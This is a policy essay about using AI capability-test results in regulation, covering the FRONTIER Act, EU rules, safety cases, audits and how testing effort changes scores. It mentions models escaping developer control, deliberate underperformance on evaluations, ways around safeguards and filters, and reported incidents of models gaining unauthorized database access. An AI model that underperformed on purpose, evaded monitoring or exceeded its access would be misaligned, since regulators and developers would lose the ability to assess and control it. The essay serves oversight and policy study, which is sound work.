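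They also argue from political principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to justify such restrictions, since forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. A supporter of gates could answer that a successful attack on a test network is an observation, which is much less controversial than a forecast. The dispute would then be about how well success on a test network predicts real harm.

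In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say a measure needs more justification if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. A gate enacted by Congress would do the first two but not the third. They also estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by months at most, so holding back a model would gain little time. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several premises of their broader view, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy.

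Developers have already faced delays without a statutory gate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts that OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but limited the first release to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July 2026. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the administration's approach has involved threats of export controls, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagree. Official review can slow a release, but the later approval doesn't mean the delay was a false alarm, since officials may have had good reason to look. The episode also gives some support to the senators who want a predictable statute, because the delay came from official discretion.

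### Who writes the test

A gate on results would also give power to whoever designs the test. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) examines how companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were technical standards. Such a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and published by a recognized body. Standards bodies usually have procedures for balancing interests and handling objections. In other fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, companies and others release evaluations before anyone has agreed on a standard, and the evaluations then take its place.

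The imitation hospital network has no employees to deceive, so a developer whose model was unusually persuasive would have reason to prefer that version of the test. Most legislators would see leaving out the employees as a technical detail, but it could decide which models went on sale. Companies can also choose the evaluations that favor them, because few people agree on which evaluations suit which purpose.

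Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies also gain influence by creating tests for child safety, election misinformation and many other subjects, which can make them appear to be experts on all of them. They cite Senate testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI testing was in its infancy compared with testing for cars and airplanes, and called for funding for measurement research. In their reading, the comparison makes evaluation look like the natural way to govern AI while giving a reason to postpone regulation. It also puts technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies, at the center of both evaluation and regulation.

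That reading may be unfair to Amodei, since many critics of the industry say the same about the state of testing. The structural point doesn't depend on his motives. It applies less to the American AI Security Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would put federal agencies in charge of the reviews, though those agencies might still borrow the companies' methods. It also applies to the present voluntary system, in which developers choose most of their own tests, so it isn't an argument for keeping that system.

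### Rules on use, transparency and liability

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defenses where attackers use a model's output, an approach they call resilience. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, they suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. For cyberattacks, they would pay for AI-assisted security testing at hospitals, schools and power grids, and reward people who report flaws. They would also add transparency requirements for developers, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

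Wang and colleagues propose that regulators follow a risk chain, the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an idea to genetic data, then to a live organism that somebody must grow, test and spread. Regulators would identify what makes each step difficult, find which existing laws depend on that difficulty, and ask whether AI reduces it. A model might combine several steps into one, or suggest materials that nobody controls. If the model only makes information easier to find, controls on laboratories and materials may still hold.

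Liability would play a smaller part than its popularity in policy debates might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor think it suits AI better than rules that act before harm occurs, but note that causation can be hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage development. Wang and colleagues point out that courts don't usually hold telephone makers responsible for crimes planned by phone. A court may also struggle to tell whose contribution caused the damage once another company has retrained a model and built it into a product. Wang and colleagues still think the original developers should bear some responsibility, because a few firms control the models everyone else builds on.

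Abdu and Jacobs want agreement on standards to come before evaluations, and they want specialists in each kind of harm and the people AI systems affect to have a say. They don't expect standards to remove the politics, and they warn that companies have shaped standards too.

An obvious weakness of resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, is that it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and institutions. They describe the federal government's record as underwhelming. If a legislature rejected license gates because hospitals could improve their defenses, and then didn't fund the improvements, those hospitals would have neither the gates nor the better defenses.

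### From unreliable tests to no legal force

Most of these writers do not say that test results should have no legal force. Barnett and Thiergart want some results to halt development. Kapoor and Narayanan say that evaluations before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. Wang and colleagues accept rules aimed at the technology itself if rules on use are impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits exceed the costs. They discuss biological weapons as a possible case. Abdu and Jacobs write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem".

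Anyone who wants to keep test results out of the law altogether must therefore also assume that evidence below some level of reliability should not count. The earlier example of 200 models, ten of them dangerous, shows how much depends on that level. A flagged model had a 32 percent chance of being dangerous, and a cleared one had a chance of about 0.6 percent. If the law allows a ban only when danger is more likely than not, and a license only when the chance of danger is below one in a thousand, neither result is good enough, and both kinds of critic are right about this test. If the law instead requires 25 percent for a ban and less than one in a hundred for a license, every flagged model can be banned and every cleared one licensed. Barnett and Thiergart could fairly answer that the example's error rates are invented and that nobody knows the rates for real tests.

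The two criticisms also apply to different results. Barnett and Thiergart's criticism undermines findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a successful attack on the test network is still good evidence that the model has one. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies mainly to findings that a model is dangerous, since a capable model may do little harm where defenses are strong. Neither criticism gives much reason to ignore a successful attack when deciding whether a developer should guard its weights more closely.

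Supporters of testing reply that other evidence may be worse. If Congress keeps test results out of the statute, officials will have to judge models on something else, perhaps training compute, the developer's assurances, experts' guesses about catastrophe, or private negotiations like those over GPT-5.6. A published test at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Alternatives to licensing need tests too, since a red line has to be drawn at some result, and hospitals can prepare better for automated attacks if somebody has shown what models can do.

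Critics who fear overregulation argue that officials often don't need to decide whether to license a model. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious one without knowing which model the customer consulted. This approach works where an attacker has to pass through a checkpoint that somebody controls. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, a risk that Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative and Barnett and Thiergart consider central.

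Barnett and Thiergart's position implies that even the best available evidence can be too weak to act on. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it has to wait when the evidence is poor, even if the alternatives to the tests are much worse. That is coherent, but it moves the argument from the quality of the tests to what would be lost by waiting, which their two papers don't try to estimate.

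Both kinds of critic also worry that a weak test can displace better evidence. An official who has a score may stop asking about security or about who will use the model. Barnett and Thiergart warn of a false sense of security, and Abdu and Jacobs argue that the language of standards gives evaluations unearned authority. Both pairs argue the point without measuring how officials behave. A legislature that accepted this warning could provide that a model's success on a test counts as evidence of ability, but that its failure doesn't count as evidence of safety.

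## The case for using test results only together with other evidence

Some researchers and lawmakers want test results to count in law but would never allow a model to be released because of a good result alone. Their reason, which Barnett and Thiergart describe, is that breaking into the imitation hospital network proves that a model can do it, but failing doesn't prove that it can't.

A success is also easier to check than a failure. The evaluators have a record of every command the model issued, so they can see whether it found the weakness itself, remembered a published solution or exploited a mistake in how they built the network. After a failure, the record shows where the model got stuck, but not what it would have done with a better harness. Even a confirmed success proves only what the model can do on the imitation network, while a real hospital may have staff watching for intruders.

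Under the resulting legal rule, a bad test result can lead to stricter duties for a developer, such as guarding the model's weights more closely or limiting who can use the model, but a good result does not relax any duties until other evidence supports it.

Such a rule could encourage poor testing, because bad results would bring a developer new duties and good results would bring no relief. A legislature could instead apply the duties to every large model from the start and lift them only when the developer produces both thorough tests and other evidence. It could also specify how hard evaluators must try, as the European rules do.

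The strength of this position depends on the other evidence. A second source adds a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the capability tests, but almost nothing if it makes the same mistakes.

### What the other evidence adds

Training compute is known before anyone tests the model, and an error in the hospital test can't affect it. But it is a poor measure of danger, so lawmakers mostly use it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

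A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in two years, so a model with that ability could fall below the American threshold. The FRONTIER Act directs the Commerce Department to consider such gains when it reviews the threshold, but the department could only raise it. The European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction.

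A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in other hazardous industries, including nuclear power and offshore oil, have long used them. For the hospital threat, the main claim might be that selling access to the model won't noticeably increase successful attacks. The narrower claims supporting it would be that amateurs can't complete an attack with the model's help, that monitoring would catch those who try, and that thieves can't get the weights. Reviewers can challenge each claim separately.

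*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would prevent it, that the model is trustworthy despite being able to cause it, or that credible AI advisers judge the system safe. An inability argument relies on capability tests, so weaknesses in the tests weaken the argument. A control argument can hold even if a test result is wrong, because the developer can assume that the model is dangerous and examine whether the safeguards would still prevent harm.

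In a safety case, the developer must explain how the evidence is supposed to support the conclusion, which a test score alone doesn't show, but the explanation adds no new evidence. The developer also chooses what to include, so a case could look complete without considering employees, such as a hospital clerk who might reveal a password.

Tests of safeguards examine the finished product. Evaluators ask it for help with an attack and try to get around its refusals and the developer's monitoring. The results don't depend on whether the capability tests were accurate, although regulators may use those tests to decide how strong the safeguards must be. Safeguard tests have the same asymmetry, though, because one successful bypass proves that a gap exists, while a month without one is much weaker evidence that there is no gap.

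If a filter blocks 99 percent of disguised requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer suspends the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 3 percent, unless the attacker opens more accounts. A useful test would therefore cover the filter and the account monitoring together. Neither protects against someone who has the weights and can run the model elsewhere.

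An audit examines the developer's practices. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information. They argue that even rigorous evaluations of a model can't verify all of those claims, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how the company makes decisions. A company can cause harm with a model it never releases. An auditor might discover that managers skipped a test to meet a launch date, or that the company released a different version from the one it tested, neither of which the hospital test would reveal.

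Audits are thus partly independent of capability tests, and they can improve the tests by uncovering runs that the developer didn't report. How much confidence they justify depends on the auditors' access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it would provide | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for frontier AI |
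| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and broader coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A law that relied on audits today would therefore depend partly on the company's honesty, and it would also need to deal with findings that go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change a model or its software and users change their behavior. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

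A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few partners and then to more customers, and watch what happens. Real users try things that evaluators didn't think of, so this evidence doesn't depend on the capability tests. But the first stage may include few people who intend harm. If one user in 10,000 would attempt an attack, a random group of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing no attackers. A group of vetted partners is probably even less likely to include one. A first stage without incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents and common ways around the safeguards than about rare attackers. Staging also works only while the developer controls access, which it loses once it publishes the weights.

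Incident reports record what has actually happened, so they can reveal dangers that no test covered. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

Regulators can also use reports to judge how good the tests are. If a model that passed the hospital test later helps someone break into a hospital, investigators may have found a false negative. With enough such cases, and a count of the models that passed, a regulator could begin to estimate the tests' error rates, which are currently unknown. But this evidence arrives after something has gone wrong. A year without reports may mean that the model is safe, that nobody has tried to misuse it, or that nobody noticed.

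Which events developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would give companies 15 days to report. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. It therefore wouldn't cover an event like the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours and count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, so a developer would probably have to report a similar breach.

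### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Each of these kinds of evidence helps estimate a different part of how much harm a model is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. The ability to attack a medium-sized network without expert help is an example of a capability threshold, while a risk threshold might allow no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

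Suppose 200 criminal groups a year would try to use the model against hospitals. The safeguards stop 90 percent of them, 5 percent of the remaining attacks succeed, and one successful attack in 100 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Multiplying these numbers (200 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01) gives 0.01 disasters a year, or about one per century. If the safeguards stopped 99 percent of the groups, the risk would fall to one per thousand years even though the model's ability hadn't changed. (A full estimate would also subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without the model.)

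The hospital test mainly helps estimate the third number, the share of attacks that succeed. Safeguard tests help estimate the second, and incident reports help estimate how many groups try and how much damage they do. This is probably the best argument for combining evidence, because even a perfect capability test would leave most of the numbers in the calculation unknown.

It also shows why a legal risk threshold would be hard to apply. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled basis for decisions but doubt that anyone can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators are ultimately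 better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act uses both ideas, but its names for them are mixed up. It would require large developers to set "risk thresholds" for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Koessler and colleagues would call these capability thresholds.

The bill's overall standard is closer to a risk threshold. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of each. That standard may permit a lot of risk. If a reviewer simply multiplied probability by size, they would accept a 5 percent chance of a trillion dollars in damage from a model with expected benefits of more than $50 billion.

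The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model providing help with certain weapons beyond what is publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers' duties grow with their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

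| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold | Publish risk assessments when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier |

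A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would be exempt from the duties in the last two rows, however capable its model was. The emergency powers would still apply to it.

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. The licensed verifier judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards meet the bill's standard.

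A verifier would review the company at least every six months and send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another 7 days to say whether that response was enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report that within 7 days. This requirement partly addresses Brundage and colleagues' concern about outdated findings, but it relies on the verifier noticing the new information.

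The FRONTIER Act's only true license gate is registration. A large developer couldn't develop, release or operate a frontier model without filing a statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a fee. The bill has no such gate for testing. A developer could release a model before a verifier had looked at it, but would have to publish its own assessment results by the day of release. It would also have to respond to a verifier's recommendations, though the bill leaves the question of when it must carry them out to regulations.

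The verifiers would also take time to start work. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the first reviews wouldn't be due until a year after it licensed a verifier able to take on clients.

The commerce secretary, rather than the verifier, would have the power to stop a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's release, its further development or the company's internal use of it. An order could apply only to certain users, or only while particular safeguards were missing. A successful attack on the hospital network could therefore lead to a ban on unmonitored access rather than on the model itself.

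The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

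These orders could rest on any kind of evidence, including tests, audits and incidents. They respect the asymmetry in one direction, since evidence of danger can stop a model. But the bill goes further than the view requires in the other direction, because a developer needs no evidence of safety to release a model. If the tests miss a dangerous ability and no audit or incident reveals it, nothing in the bill stops the model.

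LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The version that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what that clause targets.

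On November 19, 2026, Trahan outlined a revision that would override only less protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, the new version would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build new models largely without people, and submit that work to audits. Audits are well suited to that risk because the work happens inside the company, possibly long before a release test.

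### A judge's decision

Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures for severe harm, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue an order without first getting a judge's approval. The developer could then request a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

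Courts are used to weighing test results alongside documents and witnesses, so a judge could consider all the evidence. The court procedure would also make it harder for an official to stop a model for political reasons. However, it would take time, and the government would have to prove its case against a company that held much of the relevant information. Anthropic would be subject to the law it proposes, so there is good reason to examine how this burden of proof would work in practice.

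Putting the burden of proof on the government fits what tests do best, since one successful attack is evidence that the department could show a judge. But if a dangerous model passed its tests, the developer could keep selling it until the department found other evidence of the danger.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Article 55 of the AI Act is short, and much of the detail about testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way.

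Signatories have to combine model evaluations with several other sources, including general information such as past incidents and published research, analysis of how harm could arise, estimates of its likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release. The Code also sets requirements for the evaluations themselves:

- The methods must be at least state of the art, and other evaluators should be able to reproduce the results.
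- Elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could achieve, so a test for criminal groups needs tools at least as good as theirs.
- Evaluators must try to minimize the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.
- Independent outside evaluators must normally take part. A company can do without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

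Each company then defines measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what its models can do, and explains which levels it would accept. It must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, testing that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that might fail. For example, a developer that would refuse to release a model that succeeds in 10 percent of attacks on the hospital network might, with a safety margin, treat 3 percent as too high.

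The safety margin applies the asymmetry by discounting good results. It also requires more testing. A developer needs 29 straight failures to show with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 10 percent, but 99 to show that it is below 3 percent. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, so a developer could choose one too small to matter.

A signatory to the Code may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Code is therefore close to a license gate that uses test results together with other evidence, except that the developer makes the first decision. The developer must explain that decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

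### Discretion without a rule

Critics can object that a regulator with many kinds of evidence and no rule for weighing them can justify almost any decision. If the hospital test went well but the audit went badly, an official could emphasize either one, depending on whether they liked the company. The developer wouldn't know what evidence was enough, and the public couldn't tell whether the official had been too lenient. The delay to GPT-5.6 showed that officials can already slow a release without a clear public standard.

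A fixed pass mark would be more predictable, but it would leave much of the discretion with whoever designs the test.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act defend its flexibility. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues that the bill sets one public standard while letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. Policy Gradients praises it for not writing detailed technical standards into law. This flexibility would help when better tests appear, but it could also let two verifiers use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same developer. The developer would then have a reason to hire the more lenient verifier. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved were later found to fall short, but those models might already have caused harm. Verifiers would also be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic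 harm.

The bill's controls on the secretary are stronger. Each order must describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Before making a final finding, the department must apply any methods it has published for assessing the risk, though the bill doesn't require it to publish any. Officials also couldn't avoid these procedures by using another federal power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", so a secretary might apply the definition to any model on sale that could help with a major attack, or only when an attack seemed close. Developers couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

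A legislature could reduce the remaining discretion by requiring a model to pass a check for every kind of evidence before release. That rule would be clear, but it could block many harmless models. If five checks each wrongly rejected 10 percent of harmless models, and their errors were independent, together they would reject 41 percent.

The law could set fixed rules for bad results and leave officials more discretion over good ones. A confirmed attack on the test network could automatically require stronger security and a new test of the safeguards. An official who wanted to allow wider release would then have to explain in writing which evidence outweighed the attack, and whether that evidence depended on the same tests.

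## Does failing a test show that a model lacks the capability?

An official who had to justify a model's release by its failure on a dangerous-capability test would need to know how much that failure proves. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can put a firm upper limit on a model's ability, but researchers can retest the model with more effort and see how far its score rises. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test brought out and the ability a determined user could bring out.

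Besides improving the harness or training the model further, evaluators can rewrite the prompt, allow more attempts, or allow more computing time per attempt, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An attacker who uses the model over the internet can do all of this except further training, which requires the weights or a training service that the developer sells.

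### Project Naptime

Two teams provided an early measurement of the gap by running the same security tests in 2024. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta gave language models small programs with memory-handling flaws and asked for an input that would exploit each flaw. The models saw the source code and had to reply with the input alone, without writing out any reasoning. The best score on the buffer overflow tests was 0.05 out of 1. The team concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense.

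Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, retested some of the models with a harness called Naptime. They let the model reason at length, gave it a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python programs, and checked its answers automatically. They also ran up to 20 separate attempts. GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.05 in Meta's test, now scored 1.00. Their results show how much came from the harness and how much from repetition:

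| Model and type of test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, buffer overflow | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption (corrected version) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

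Repeated attempts with Meta's prompt helped Gemini 1.5 Pro little, and Glazunov and Brand expected scores from that approach to level off at around 0.50 for any model. Evaluators with a poor setup can therefore run a test many times and still miss the capability. The prompt also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 after 20 attempts with Naptime, and up to 0.72 once the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

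Better elicitation didn't make every model look capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, apparently because it couldn't use the tools reliably. Retesting can also overstate a model's capability. On the memory corruption tests, the best score first rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of the programs had an accidental flaw that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw, the best score fell to 0.58.

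They also cautioned that these puzzles, which always contain a flaw, are much easier than real security research. But a license gate based on the buffer overflow tests would have cleared GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and flagged it in June, even though only the testing had changed.

### Harnesses in 2026

Evaluators no longer make models answer without reasoning, but the harness can still change a score greatly. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. It does not test dangerous capabilities, but it allows a clear comparison because the organizers ran the same model with two harnesses.

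OpenAI was surprised by how badly its GPT-5.6 Sol model did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries (compaction), the score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent.

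OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the nonprofit that runs the benchmark later found a large gap too, on games it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7 percent using OpenAI's features, well above its best result without them.

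ARC Prize plans to report both scores because the standard-harness score compares companies' models under identical conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator concerned about misuse would need at least the second score, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products and any customer would benefit from them. Requiring every developer to use one official harness could hide what some of their models can do, even though the rule sounds fair.

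Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate the improvement between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's coverage had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the lower figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement.

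Some comparisons find no gap between harnesses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's fairly simple harnesses with the programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Neither company's harness seemed to do better, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A modest difference would be hard to detect, though, because such estimates are imprecise. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

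A regulator relying on published research often can't tell how hard the researchers tried to bring out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluated language models. Among the papers on reasoning models that it examined in full text, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. It also illustrates how small shortfalls can compound. If nine testing choices each bring out 95 percent of a model's ability, and their effects are independent, together they bring out only 63 percent. At 90 percent each, they bring out 39 percent. In practice the choices interact, and one can partly make up for another.

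### Computing time and repeated attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to let older and newer models work for longer on some of AISI's private cyber tasks, giving them much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

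AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. It cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity.

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because a constant limit makes old and new models comparable. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the limit understates what models can do. The six longest tasks would each take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of them under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A score can therefore be good evidence of a trend without being good evidence that a model lacks an ability.

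A wider study by AISI researchers and colleagues, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the benefit varies greatly with the task. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On five of them, they measured the gain from raising the token budget above the most that published evaluations typically allow, and the gain from letting a model submit further answers after its first. The average gains below are in percentage points and can't be added together because they overlap.

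| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Further answers |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The first two budget gains are averages, and the gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath results rest on only 12 problems. On HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, a larger token budget made almost no difference. If the same were true of a biological weapons test, a model's failure at the usual budget would be fairly good evidence that it would also fail with more tokens. On the cyber puzzles, however, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

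McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, but a real user benefits only if they can tell which one that is. Someone breaking into a server finds out quickly whether the latest attempt worked, while an amateur with ten versions of a laboratory procedure may have no safe way to check them. On Humanity's Last Exam, further answers added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A regulator should therefore expect repeated attempts to matter more in cybersecurity than in most work on biological weapons.

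McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually had a bigger lead over older ones at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A test with a small fixed budget could therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. They used a single simple harness and regard their results as a lower bound. Like the Naptime and ARC-AGI-3 comparisons, theirs did not include further training, so the measured gaps leave out any gains that someone with the weights could get from it.

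### What a series of failures can show

Even with ideal elicitation, a model can fail by chance, as in the earlier example of twenty attempts. If a model fails *n* independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
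|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of failing three attempts in a row. With five attempts, the number McFadyen and colleagues used for each task, the chance is still 17 percent.

Running more attempts is affordable for one task but expensive for a whole suite. AISI reports that a run at its limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average. At that price, 300 attempts at one task would cost $3,000, and 300 attempts at each of the 71 puzzles in the suite that McFadyen and colleagues examined would cost $213,000. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI could easily pay that, but a university laboratory or a new state testing center might struggle to.

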